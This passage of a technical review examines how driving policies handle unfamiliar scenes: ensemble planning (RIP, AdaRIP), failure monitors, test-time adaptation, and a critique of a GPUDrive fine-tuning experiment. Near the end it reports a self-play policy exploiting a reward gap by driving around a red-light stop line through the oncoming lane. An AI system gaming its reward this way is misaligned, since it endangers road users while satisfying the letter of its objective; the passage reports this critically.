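$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\left[\log q(y \mid x;\theta_k)\right].$$

A high variance indicates epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data could remove. The variance stays low at a junction where experts turn left as often as right, because every model can learn that both turns are common, so their scores agree.

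To choose a path, RIP takes each candidate's lowest score from any model and picks the candidate for which this is highest:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_y\left[\min_k \log q(y \mid x;\theta_k) + \log p(G \mid y)\right].$$

The last term favours paths that end near the goal $G$.

Suppose a car reaches its first roundabout and has three plans that end equally close to the goal. Plan A drives over the central island, plan B turns into oncoming traffic, and plan C slows down and follows the curve. Three models might score them like this:

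| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst score | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −9 | −7 | −9 | −5.7 | 11.6 |
| B | −8 | −1 | −6 | −8 | −5.0 | 8.7 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2.7 | 0.2 |

A planner with only model 1 would choose plan A, one with only model 2 would choose plan B, and RIP chooses plan C. The scores are natural logarithms, so model 2 assigns plan A about 1/400 of the probability it assigns plan C.

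Filos and colleagues also tried choosing the plan with the best mean score. Plan C also has the best mean here, but the two rules can lead to different choices. For example, a plan with scores of −1, −1 and −9 has a better mean but a worse minimum than a plan with three scores of −4.

RIP searches for paths by gradient-based optimisation, which is slow. Choosing from a library of 64 typical expert paths was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it was much less useful in unfamiliar ones. Other planners that choose from a fixed set of paths may have the same problem, since the set may not contain a good one for a new layout.

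### CARNOVEL and its three scores

To test the method, Filos and colleagues built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA scenes with features missing from the training data. All policies learned from recordings of CARLA's autopilot in Town 1. They then drove through unusual turns, hills, roundabouts and a busy town, with ten drives per route. The table gives success rates in percent, with the paper's standard errors:

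| Scenes (drives) | Single model | Ensemble, best score | Ensemble, mean score | Ensemble, worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns (70) | 74 ± 11 | 69 ± 9 | 84 ± 14 | 87 ± 14 |
| Hills (40) | 70 ± 11 | 75 ± 0 | 98 ± 8 | 88 ± 13 |
| Roundabouts (50) | 20 ± 9 | 6 ± 10 | 38 ± 6 | 42 ± 6 |
| Busy town (110) | 47 ± 15 | 51 ± 21 | 65 ± 23 | 63 ± 5 |

The single model is a deep imitative model, a design introduced in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control* (2018). According to Filos and colleagues, it had solved almost all of the usual CARLA tasks when trained in Town 1 and tested in Town 2. It succeeded only 20% of the time in roundabouts, so its results in Town 2 were a poor guide to how it would drive in other unfamiliar scenes.

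Worst-case planning beat the single model in every group, but the standard errors are large. On unusual turns, the difference is 13 points with a standard error of about 18. The evidence is strongest for roundabouts, where the difference is 22 points with a standard error of about 11, though worst-case planning still failed in more than half of its roundabout drives.

The improvement came from giving weight to the models that scored a path poorly, not from having several models alone. In the version in the best-score column, the planner accepts a path if any one model scores it highly, and it did worse than the single model on turns and roundabouts.

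Success rates don't show whether a policy noticed that a scene was new, so CARNOVEL adds three scores:

- The detection score is the correlation between a policy's uncertainty and its infractions, measured over four-second windows.
- The recovery score is the percentage of successful manoeuvres in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail.
- The adaptation score is the rise in success rate as the number of expert demonstrations in the new scenes grows.

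To test detection, Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes per method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before each. RIP's variance was a useful warning, but the single model's probability for its plan was not, so a single model can apparently assign high probability to its plan shortly before it crashes. *Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2022) later reused CARNOVEL and compared its method with RIP and the single model.

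### Asking an expert

Sometimes every candidate plan is bad. If plan C were missing from the example above, RIP would choose B and drive into oncoming traffic, because −8 is better than −9. However, B's variance of 8.7 could trigger a request for help.

AdaRIP, the adaptive version of RIP, plans as RIP does at each step and computes the variance of the chosen plan. If the variance exceeds a threshold, AdaRIP requests a path from an expert, drives it, stores it with the observation, and updates the models on the stored examples. Engineers use validation data to set a threshold that keeps the share of missed dangers at a chosen level. DAgger instead queries the expert about every state the policy visits, which would exhaust a human driver.

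With a threshold of 5, plan B would trigger a request for help from AdaRIP but plan C would not, even though the roundabout is equally new in both cases. The request depends on how much the models disagree about the plan AdaRIP is about to drive, so AdaRIP doesn't interrupt the driver when the models agree on a plan.

In CARNOVEL's hardest scenes, success rose as the number of demonstrations grew. These came from CARLA's autopilot, which responds instantly, but a human driver would need time to look up and understand the scene. Filos and colleagues concede that AdaRIP is prone to forgetting and needs many samples, and they address neither problem. Remedies for forgetting generally require old scenes to train on or test against, which is easier offline. The uncertainty estimates can also help offline, for instance in choosing which new scenes to train on, as RoCA does.

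### Unfamiliar scenes and impending failures

A novelty detector can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. In Fail2Drive, for instance, irrelevant objects caused few failures, so a car that stopped for all of them would mostly stop unnecessarily. The detector can also give no warning before a failure in an ordinary-looking scene.

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) compared novelty alarms with classifiers trained on a system's past errors. It rated each by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen success, so guessing rates 0.5. For LaneSegNet, which draws lane maps from camera images, the best novelty alarm reached 0.73. A classifier that used the network's internal features reached 0.78, and one that used only the finished map reached 0.83.

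The same pattern held for VAD, a planner. A classifier using its internal planning features scored 0.87, while one using only the planned path, the car's motion and the route command scored 0.92. Adding internal features to the simpler classifiers did not clearly improve them. An engineer may therefore be able to build a good alarm without access to a planner's internals, but will need examples of the planner's failures.

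The open-loop VAD test on nuScenes counted an average path error above two metres as a failure. That error is calculated partly from the planned path, which gave the simpler classifier an advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with failures that depend on information the simpler classifier lacked, such as the distance to other road users. Internal features still gave no measurable improvement.

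In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on the internal features of frozen planners to recognise the two seconds before a collision, a traffic-light or stop-sign violation, or a departure from the route. In closed-loop tests on DriveTransformer, the monitor caught 49.7% of failures in advance, with false alarms in 5% of safe frames. A simpler check of whether successive plans agree caught 50.5%, although the monitor was better at ranking individual frames.

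A 5% false-alarm rate means three seconds of warnings in every minute of safe driving. Liang and colleagues chose this threshold using the test routes, and one fixed in advance might do worse. The average warning time was 0.70 seconds with missed failures counted as zero, or about 1.4 seconds for detected failures alone.

Work on robot arms and similar machines suggests combining warning signals. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) raises an alarm based on both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. It measures uncertainty by entropy because variance is misleading when several actions are valid. For example, a car that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce plans that vary widely but are all safe.

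### Updating the planner on unlabelled data

Test-time adaptation changes a policy's parameters while the policy is in use, without labels or an expert. Fang and colleagues' method adjusts only the scale and offset values in some of the network's normalisation layers. In the planner UniAD, these are 30,208 of about 132 million parameters. Across six planners, an update took an average of 20 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics processor.

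Each update tries to reduce

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(q_i) + \lambda \left\lVert \hat p_t - p_t \right\rVert^2.$$

The first term measures uncertainty in perception. It applies $h(q) = -q\ln q-(1-q)\ln(1-q)$ to each output probability $q_i$, such as the probability that an object is a car. The value of $h$ is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.20 for 95%. For the second term, the method reruns the planner on the previous frame and compares the current position it predicts, $\hat p_t$, with the car's actual position, $p_t$. Fang and colleagues weight the terms equally ($\lambda = 1$).

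Three safeguards limit the updates. The method keeps a slowly moving average of past parameters, called the teacher, and clips every adjusted parameter to within 0.005 of it. It then checks whether the new parameters predict the car's current position better than the old ones did, and restores the old ones if not. On nuScenes it also returns to the original parameters at the start of every scene.

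In the transfer from Boston to Singapore, the method improved SparseDrive in all three districts:

| District | Path error before | Path error after | Lost accuracy recovered | Collision rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 9.9% | 0.51%, 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 35.6% | 0.45%, 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 21.3% | 0.10%, 0.06% |

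The recovered share is the reduction in a district's error divided by the original gap between that error and Boston's 0.61 m. In Holland Village, it is 0.07/0.71. At least 64% of the gap remained in every district, and the district with the largest gap improved least. The gap also includes any difference in difficulty between the Boston and Singapore test scenes, which no adaptation could remove.

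#### The recorded driver's help

These gains may not carry over to a car that drives itself. A human drove the car in nuScenes, so the "actual position" in the loss shows what a competent local driver has just done. The method has no access to the driver's future path, but it repeatedly adjusts the planner towards the driver's recent behaviour.

A self-driving car's position results from its own earlier plans. If it plans to enter the wrong lane and does so, its predicted and actual positions match, so the second term of the loss shows no error.

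An experiment with UniAD suggests that the recorded motion matters a lot. Fang and colleagues added heavy noise to the camera images and tested each term alone, with the safeguards in place. The perception term recovered 1.4% of the lost path accuracy, the motion term recovered 20.2%, and the two together recovered 29.5%. The motion term alone slightly increased collisions, so the perception term was still useful.

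The closed-loop evidence is limited. Fang and colleagues ran five planners on ten CARLA routes with noisy images, and adaptation raised the driving score of all five. The number of successful routes rose by two for SimLingo and by one for TCP, and did not change for the other three. With adaptation, TransFuser++ had collisions on four routes instead of seven. With only ten routes, chance could account for much of this. Where the researchers tried several configurations, they also reported the one with the highest adapted score. The test used image noise, so it provides little evidence about closed-loop driving in a new city.

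#### Centaur

Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur*, adapt a planner without using the car's motion. Their base planner, Hydra-MDP, scores 8,192 candidate paths and drives the one with the highest score. Centaur samples 100 of them, groups these into five directions from sharp left to sharp right, and adds up the scores in each group. If $s_a$ is the share of the total in direction $a$, the uncertainty is

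$$H = -\sum_{a=1}^{5} s_a \ln s_a.$$

This "cluster entropy" is zero if one direction has the whole score and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if all five have equal shares. Before each plan, Centaur adjusts the part of the network that scores paths, taking one small step to lower the entropy averaged over four earlier frames. It then tends not to choose an isolated high-scoring path in a direction where paths generally score low.

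On NAVSIM the score rose from 90.3 to 92.6, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. The near-collision score improved from 93.9 to 98.0. How the paths are grouped may matter little, since a version that groups them by predicted outcome scored 91.9 on the official leaderboard, against 92.1 for Centaur, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3.

The effect varied by scene type. In a set of hard frames, the score rose from 32.6 to 76.5 in roundabouts and fell from 71.6 to 59.3 where the car had to yield, for example to pedestrians. These groups have only seven and eleven frames, respectively. Sima and colleagues also used Hydra-MDP's scores to guide the search for hard frames, which probably favours any altered version of that planner.

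Centaur's result does not depend on a recorded driver's motion in the way Fang and colleagues' result does. But the method can only strengthen a direction the planner already scores well, and it has no outside information about which direction is right. Sima and colleagues have not tested it in closed-loop driving.

### Confident errors

All uncertainty-based methods have trouble when a planner is confident in a wrong plan. Ensemble models train on resamples of the same recordings, so they can all learn the same shortcut, such as PlanT 2.0's swerve for cones in the wrong lane. If three models each gave that swerve a score of −1, the variance would be zero and the worst score would be excellent, so RIP would execute the plan without triggering a request for help.

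The switch from Boston to Singapore is a more serious example. Resampling Boston's recordings never produces left-hand traffic, so all the models could agree on driving on the right. Cluster entropy would also be low, so Centaur's update would leave the plan unchanged or make the planner more certain of it. Sima and colleagues show a milder case in which one update could not overturn a confident plan that left the drivable area.

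An alarm based on the observations might still detect that Singapore's streets look different. That would be a reason to combine it with an ensemble, although it could not indicate which side to drive on. When engineers know about a difference in advance, a map or a rule is a much better safeguard than relying on disagreement among the models' outputs.

### Changing the model of a moving car

A policy that changes on the road is no longer quite the one engineers tested before release. Two cars that start with the same software can also end up with different parameters after driving different streets, which makes a failure harder to reproduce.

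Small errors can build up over successive updates. In one stretch of frames, adaptation with safeguards improved SparseDrive's path error, but when Fang and colleagues removed the safeguards, the error became worse than without adaptation. Even the full method made performance worse in some scenes. It also checks each update using only the car's position, so an update can pass while increasing the risk of a collision.

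Clipping limits sudden changes better than slow ones because the teacher also changes. With the published settings, the teacher can shift by up to 0.001 per frame, so over 40 frames it can drift by 0.04, eight times the clipping radius. Resetting to the original parameters every 20 seconds limits this drift on nuScenes, but a continuous drive has no such natural breaks, so engineers would have to decide when to reset.

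The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. In a test with UniAD, Fang and colleagues combined motion blur with errors in both. With typical errors of 1 m and 2 degrees, adaptation recovered 57.5% of the lost path accuracy. With 2 m and 5 degrees it recovered 3.9%, and with 4 m and 10 degrees it made the path slightly worse. They leave the question of when to start, pause and resume adaptation to future work.

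### Stopping or handing over

A car can respond to an alarm without learning anything, for example by switching to a fallback controller. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes monitors that compare a planned path with the predicted motion of other road users and make this switch when they detect a hazard. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that monitoring will remain necessary even as policies improve, because nobody can fully control the conditions in which they operate.

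How much a fallback disrupts driving depends on how often false alarms trigger it. Sima and colleagues tested cluster entropy as an alarm for plans that scored zero. With a threshold of 0.8, it caught 62.8% of them, and its overall accuracy was 73.6%. Since 15.6% of the cases were failures, about a quarter of the plans that did not fail also triggered the alarm, and only one alarm in three was correct. The threshold also misses cases where a planner's score is split evenly between two directions, because the entropy is then only 0.69.

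When Sima and colleagues replaced suspect plans with the nearest of 20 generally safe paths, near-collisions became rarer, but the progress score fell from 86.5 to 8.2. The detection figures imply that the alarm affected about 30% of plans, and replacing that many could not have lowered the progress score below about 55. The fallback must therefore have acted far more often in this test, so the result probably exaggerates how much progress a well-tuned fallback would lose.

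If an alarm is right with probability $p$, stopping is worthwhile when $p\,C_{\text{crash}} > C_{\text{stop}}$, where $C_{\text{crash}}$ is the harm from the crash that stopping would prevent and $C_{\text{stop}}$ is the harm from the stop itself. If one alarm in three is real, stopping is worthwhile when the crash would be more than three times as bad as the stop. This is almost always true on a quiet street at low speed. On a motorway or in the middle of a junction, a sudden stop can itself cause a crash, so slowing down or continuing to a safer place may be better.

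Handing over to a human needs more warning than stopping does. When Liang and colleagues' monitor gave a warning, it gave 1.4 seconds, enough for a car braking at 6 m/s² to slow by about 30 km/h. A driver who was not watching the road would have little chance to take over in that time. Handing over makes more sense when the difficulty is known early, such as when roadworks are visible from a distance or the route leaves the area where engineers tested the policy.

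Current evidence suggests that when a car cannot handle a scene, slowing down, stopping or handing over control early is safer than adapting the policy while driving. Test-time adaptation is better suited to modest, lasting changes such as fog or sensor noise, with a fixed copy of the policy to return to. If the correct behaviour itself has changed, as in left-hand traffic, engineers should deal with that before the car drives there.

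## An experiment in fine-tuning a policy for fifteen minutes

Engineers can avoid most of the risks of adapting a policy on the road by fine-tuning it beforehand and testing the result before release. The main evidence that fine-tuning can take minutes comes from the self-play policy that reached only 53.5% of its goals when they lay behind the cars. After 15 minutes of further training on those scenes, it reached all of them. Cornelisse and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The strength of the evidence depends on how they trained the policy and what they tested afterwards.

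### Scenes, network and reward

*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that can generate over a million steps per second on a graphics processor (GPU). In Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment, a step is one car's decision and covers a tenth of a second. Each goal is where the recorded car was after nine seconds, so the task should be possible.

The network has about 50,000 parameters, compared with about 132 million in the planner UniAD. The smaller network first processes the car's own state, the road points and the other vehicles separately, then combines the results and passes them to two output layers. The actor layer gives a probability for each of the 91 actions, and the critic layer estimates how much more reward the car will collect.

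The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, minus 0.75 for each collision and each departure from the road. Cars carry on after a collision, so one car can collect several penalties in a scene. A car driving at random hits road edges far more often than it reaches its goal, and Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a policy can therefore learn to stand still. Their remedy is to keep the policy's actions varied enough early in training that some cars reach their goals by chance.

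### Proximal policy optimisation

Cornelisse and colleagues train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO alternates between collecting experience and updating the network. To collect experience, copies of the current policy drive all the cars for 524,288 steps, and the computer stores each observation, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to that action.

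PPO then estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than the critic expected. For a single step, the surprise is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $V(o)$ is the critic's estimate for observation $o$, and the discount factor $\gamma = 0.99$ makes later rewards count for less. A goal five seconds away is worth $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, so the policy has a reason to arrive early. If the critic's estimate rises from 0.6 to 0.7 after an action that earns no immediate reward, $\delta_t$ is $0.99 \times 0.7 - 0.6 = 0.093$, and the action was better than expected.

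An action's consequences can take several steps to appear, so PPO adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \lambda = 0.95.$$

This sum is called the advantage. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A_t\right)\right], \qquad w_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}.$$

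The ratio $w_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose the old policy chose an action with probability 10% and the action worked well. Raising the probability to 12% improves the objective, but raising it further doesn't improve it any more. This clipping keeps the policy from changing too much based on one batch. PPO goes through each batch twice in small portions, which makes 64 updates with these settings. It then discards the batch and lets the new policy drive.

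Training took 24 hours on one A100 GPU and covered about 2 billion steps, or more than six years of driving time. An early version of the paper gives 1 billion steps for the same result. The scores were still improving slowly when training ended.

### The number of training scenes

Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes to find out how many a policy needs to drive as well in held-out scenes as in its training scenes. They found no significant difference in performance between training and held-out scenes for policies trained on 10,000 or more. The policy trained on 10,000 scenes reached 99.81% of goals in the held-out scenes, with 0.44% of cars colliding and 0.31% leaving the road.

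Policies trained on fewer scenes performed worse on held-out scenes, presumably because a policy can learn moves that work in its training scenes but fail elsewhere. The same could happen when someone fine-tunes a policy on 13 scenes.

Leaving out the cars that start within two metres of their goals raises the collision rate on the training scenes from 0.38% to 0.5% and the off-road rate from 0.26% to 0.6%. Cornelisse and colleagues estimate that their cars crash about once every 10 kilometres. They cite a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found one crash per 24,800 kilometres.

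### Failures in held-out scenes

Although more than 99% of cars succeeded, 896 of the 10,000 held-out scenes (about 9%) were unsolved. A scene counts as unsolved if any car collides, leaves the road or misses its goal, and a crowded scene has many cars that could fail. If a scene had 30 cars and each had an independent 0.3% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure would be $1 - 0.997^{30}$, or 8.6%. In most unsolved scenes, only a small share of cars failed. Averaged over all held-out scenes, at most 0.89% of cars failed, which works out to at most about one car in ten in the unsolved scenes.

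Cornelisse and colleagues examined the worst 0.5% of scenes for each type of failure, about 50 scenes per type. Roundabouts made up 15% of the scenes with the highest collision rates. Tight corners, narrow lane entries and car parks also caused trouble, especially for large vehicles. Other failures came from crowded junctions and fast roads, where cars have to make room for each other, and from distant goals that left cars little time to wait for a gap.

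The 15% figure doesn't give a failure rate for roundabouts, because the paper doesn't report how common they are in the held-out set. If they made up 1% of held-out scenes, they would be 15 times as common among the worst collision scenes as overall. Roundabouts are probably a weakness, but the fine-tuning experiment did not include them.

### Goals behind the cars

For the out-of-distribution test, Cornelisse and colleagues chose 13 scenes, with 27 cars in total, from the test data and moved each car's goal behind it. They picked scenes where the new goals were valid and reachable. Goals behind the car are rare in the training data, and the policy had hardly ever needed to make a complex U-turn.

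| Scenes | Goals reached | Collided | Off-road | Did not arrive, without a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 held-out scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% | 0.14% |
| 13 scenes, original goals | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 13 scenes, goals behind | 53.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| The same 13 after fine-tuning | 100% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

Before fine-tuning, roughly a dozen of the 27 cars were failing, and fine-tuning had to teach the policy to handle those. Most of them stayed on the road without crashing but didn't reach their goals in nine seconds. Results varied widely between scenes, with a standard deviation of 38.4 points, so the average of 53.5% has a standard error of about 11 points.

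The policy then trained on the same 13 scenes by self-play and reached every goal within 15 minutes. In the scene that Cornelisse and colleagues illustrate, each car makes a U-turn.

The paper does not report how often cars collided or left the road after fine-tuning. The tuned policy may well have driven cleanly, but the 100% success rate alone is not evidence that it did, because cars continue after a collision. Hitting another car once and then arriving can even score better than giving up, because the discounted reward for arriving exceeds 0.75 when a car is less than about 2.8 seconds from its goal.

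The scene files are also worth checking before repeating the test. An early version of Cornelisse and colleagues' paper gives the new goal as the original goal's coordinates minus the starting coordinates. If a car starts 10 metres along a road and its goal is at 40 metres, this puts the new goal at 30 metres, still ahead of the car, while mirroring the goal behind the car would put it at −20 metres. The formula is probably a slip in the text, since the illustrated goals do lie behind the cars.

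### Thirteen scenes and millions of steps

Although there are only thirteen scenes, a simulator can replay them thousands of times. At the pretraining rate of 2 billion steps a day, 15 minutes is about 21 million steps, or 24 days of driving time. Spread over 27 cars with at most 91 steps per attempt, that is about 8,500 attempts per car. At the pretraining batch size, these steps would make up about 40 batches and allow about 2,500 updates.

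This is an estimate, because the paper does not report the number of fine-tuning steps. If pretraining covered 1 billion steps in a day, according to the early version of the paper, the estimate halves. Later measurements of GPUDrive's training speed, between 30,000 and 50,000 steps per second, would put the estimate at 27 to 45 million steps. In every case, the policy practiced far more than the small number of scenes suggests.

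The fifteen minutes is computing time on a particular simulator. It would not carry over to a method that needs a human to demonstrate the right path or a real car to drive it. A real car would need 21 hours of driving to practise one nine-second manoeuvre 8,500 times, not counting the time to return to the start or repair any damage.

### Tuning and testing on the same scenes

The more serious problem is that Cornelisse and colleagues tuned and tested the policy on the same 13 scenes. They report no test on new scenes with goals behind the cars, in either the main text or the appendices. The policy would score 100% whether it had learned to turn round wherever the road allows it or had learned only 27 manoeuvres that work from 27 starting positions.

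The second possibility is realistic even for such a small network, because the road points and vehicle positions it receives are easily enough to tell 13 scenes apart. The study's results also show that policies trained on too few scenes do worse in new ones. A pretrained policy can already steer and avoid obstacles, so starting from one may reduce this problem, but nobody has measured by how much.

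One conclusion in the paper is headed "Fine-tuning quickly improves performance in unseen scenarios." The policy had not seen these scenes before fine-tuning, but it had practised in them for 15 minutes by the time it reached 100%. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the result more carefully in *CounterPlay*, saying that the policy can be fine-tuned within minutes on a few hand-designed rare scenarios.

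The paper also reports no test of old skills after fine-tuning. Every goal in the 13 scenes lay behind a car, so the new training never rewarded driving forward to a goal. A policy that had started to turn round whenever it could would not have lost any reward. PPO's clipping gives little protection because it limits change relative to the previous batch, not the original policy. An action that starts with a probability of 0.05% and becomes 20% more likely with each batch reaches more than 70% after 40 batches. Some later self-play methods add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but Cornelisse and colleagues don't describe one.

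The experiment also doesn't compare the fine-tuned policy with one trained from scratch on the 13 scenes. Kazemkhani and colleagues report that policies trained in GPUDrive can learn to reach their goals in minutes, and that training on thousands of scenes takes hours. A new policy might therefore have learned to drive the 27 cars well in a similar time. If so, the short training time would reflect the simulator's speed more than the value of pretraining.

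The new scenes differed from the training scenes in only one way. The roads came from the same dataset, the traffic consisted of copies of the policy, and with about two controlled cars per scene, the cars had little need to negotiate. The simulation had no camera images, pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. A real car making a U-turn would have to recognise a gap in oncoming traffic and judge whether a pedestrian was about to step out, and 15 minutes of this training would not teach it to do either.

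### What the result does support

The same small network that had failed to reach almost half of the goals could reach all of them after a short period of fine-tuning. Its inputs, actions and size were therefore sufficient for the task, and the original failures came from what it had learned. When a policy fails in this way, there is good reason to try more training before designing a new network.

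The pretrained policy was also good enough to learn the skill by trial and error. PPO can only reinforce what the cars actually do, and a car is rewarded for a goal only when it reaches it. If no car had ever reached a goal behind it, PPO would have had no success to learn from. But the policy could already reach about half of the goals before fine-tuning, and random variation in its actions probably produced a few successes among the rest. Practice in one scene may also have helped in another, because all the cars share one policy. Success rates for each scene during training would show whether this happened, but the paper does not report them.

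By the same reasoning, fast fine-tuning will probably fail when a manoeuvre needs a long sequence of unusual actions. Random variation may never produce that sequence, and 15 more minutes of the same practice would then achieve little.

Cornelisse and colleagues moved the goals and kept the existing reward, so no human had to demonstrate a U-turn. This makes new cases easy to add. DAgger would have needed an expert at these rare manoeuvres, who can be hard to find.

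The policy learned without demonstrations, however, so it does not necessarily drive as people do. It scored 0.629 out of 1 on a benchmark of realistic driving, while a model that learned from human driving scored 0.720. The policy's closest simulated paths were on average 8.2 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 1.5 metres for the other model, even though the policy was given the endpoint of each recorded path.

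Cornelisse and colleagues wanted simulated cars that reliably do what a test engineer specifies, and for that purpose tuning and testing on the same scenes is less of a problem. An engineer who needs another car to turn round in front of an autonomous vehicle in one scene can fine-tune the policy on that scene, and the policy doesn't have to work anywhere else. The overlap is a problem only when someone cites the result as evidence that a policy can learn to drive in a new kind of place in 15 minutes.

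### Later work with GPUDrive and PufferDrive

No published study appears to have repeated the backward-goal experiment, but several have built on the simulator or the method.

*PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a much faster successor to GPUDrive that trains at about 300,000 steps per second on a single GPU. Training a policy from scratch on 10,000 Waymo scenes now takes about 15 minutes instead of 24 hours. This figure is separate from the 15 minutes of fine-tuning. PufferDrive runs about 270 million steps in 15 minutes, 13 times the estimate for the fine-tuning run, so training time says little about the amount of training unless the number of steps is also given.

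Choosing scenes well can also save time. Koprulu, Paz and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in GPUDrive and prioritised the scenes a policy could learn most from. One of their measures is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of cars that reach their goals. It is highest when half succeed and zero when all or none do. Selecting scenes by such measures brought policies to a 99% success rate a billion steps earlier than choosing scenes at random, and cut the training time by 77%. This supports spending extra training on scenes that a policy only sometimes solves. But these policies were trained from scratch, and the result doesn't show how well a policy generalises from a handful of scenes.

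CounterPlay is closer to fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues start with a self-play policy trained for 100 billion steps and train it for another billion. When a car fails, their method goes back to an earlier moment in the scene and lets the car try again with a more cautious or more aggressive driving style. It keeps a successful retry only if the retry doesn't cause another vehicle to leave the road, collide, or collide sooner. The same style must also succeed again with fresh random choices. The policy then learns to imitate the retry while continuing ordinary self-play.

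The extra training improved the policy's benchmark scores in all eight types of surrounding traffic that Wei and colleagues tested. Both CounterPlay and the 15-minute experiment added about 1% to the original training, but CounterPlay's 1% was nearly 50 times as many steps. Ordinary self-play with the same amount of extra training did not achieve the same balance between completing tasks and avoiding collisions. Wei and colleagues explain that a well-trained policy often repeats its mistakes in the same situation, for example by waiting for a gap until time runs out. So although ordinary self-play succeeded on 13 backward-goal scenes, it may not fix failures that remain after billions of training steps.

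*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) also suggests that self-play policies can struggle in new places. Sisask and colleagues used PufferDrive to train two policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for eight to ten days. On a standard set of CARLA routes, the policies had driving scores of 30 and 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow, a larger self-play system. They sometimes stopped in the middle of tight turns even when they had room to finish. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were out-of-distribution because their policies, unlike Gigaflow, had not trained on CARLA maps. They did not test whether fine-tuning on a few tight turns would fix this.

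Their study also shows that when a reward replaces demonstrations, the policy can exploit gaps in the reward. The policy lost reward if it crossed a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they examined, the car went around the line through the oncoming lane. An engineer who fine-tunes a policy for a place with new rules has to write a reward for each rule, and further training can make the policy better at exploiting any gaps in those rewards.

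Broader pretraining might make some fine-tuning unnecessary. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained Gigaflow's policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. Koprulu and colleagues note that it did better than specialised policies on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax (another simulator based on Waymo data) without training on any of them. Like Cornelisse and colleagues' policy, it learned from exact positions instead of camera images.

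### An experiment that would settle the question

A better test would use several hundred backward-goal scenes from many locations, tuning the policy on some and testing it on the rest, with no location in both groups. The researchers should report U-turns and reversing separately, because a policy that learns to back up ten metres has not necessarily learned to turn round. Repeating the test with roundabouts would show whether the result also holds for unfamiliar road layouts.

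Fine-tuning a policy on 13, 50 and 200 scenes would show how many it needs. The researchers should repeat each run from a random network, to measure the benefit of pretraining, and repeat it from the pretrained policy with ordinary scenes mixed in, to see whether this prevents forgetting. After every run, they should test the policy on the new backward-goal scenes and the original 10,000 held-out scenes. They would record collisions and departures from the road as well as goals reached, and count training steps as well as minutes.

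The strong reading of the 15-minute result would be right, at least for this skill and simulator, if the policy tuned on 13 scenes reached nearly all the goals in new backward-goal scenes and still reached 99.8% in ordinary ones. A score near 53.5% on the new scenes would mean it had mostly memorised its 27 manoeuvres. If success rose steadily with the number of tuning scenes, engineers would know roughly how many scenes to collect for a similar skill.

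Training would take little computing time. At PufferDrive's speed, 21 million steps take about 70 seconds. Combining three sizes of tuning set, two starting points, training with and without ordinary scenes, and five random seeds gives 60 runs, which would take about 70 minutes in total, excluding the tests. Preparing several hundred valid scenes would take longer, although PufferDrive's scenario editor should help.

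## Adapting a policy to a new city: methods, data and time

The 15-minute experiment moved the cars' goals but kept the same kind of roads and traffic. A new city changes roads, rules and traffic together. Wang and colleagues describe collecting recordings of human driving there as a slow and expensive part of adaptation. Methods therefore differ most in what they need from the target city. Ordinary fine-tuning needs recordings of people driving there. Some methods, including test-time adaptation, can use recordings without labels, and others need only a map.

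### NOMAD: self-play on the target city's map

NOMAD ("no data map-based self-play for autonomous driving"), a method from Wang and colleagues, takes a policy cloned from human driving in the source city and improves it by self-play in simulated traffic on the target city's map.

The main experiment used a policy cloned from 3,200 nine-second nuPlan scenes in Boston. The policy receives about 3,000 numbers describing the car, its goal, and the road and vehicles within 100 metres. Ten times a second, it chooses how far to move forwards, how far to move sideways and how much to turn, each from 256 values. A single action can shift the car two metres sideways or turn it by 45 degrees, which no real car can do in a tenth of a second. The simulator does not prevent such moves, so training has to discourage them.

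#### Scenes made from the map

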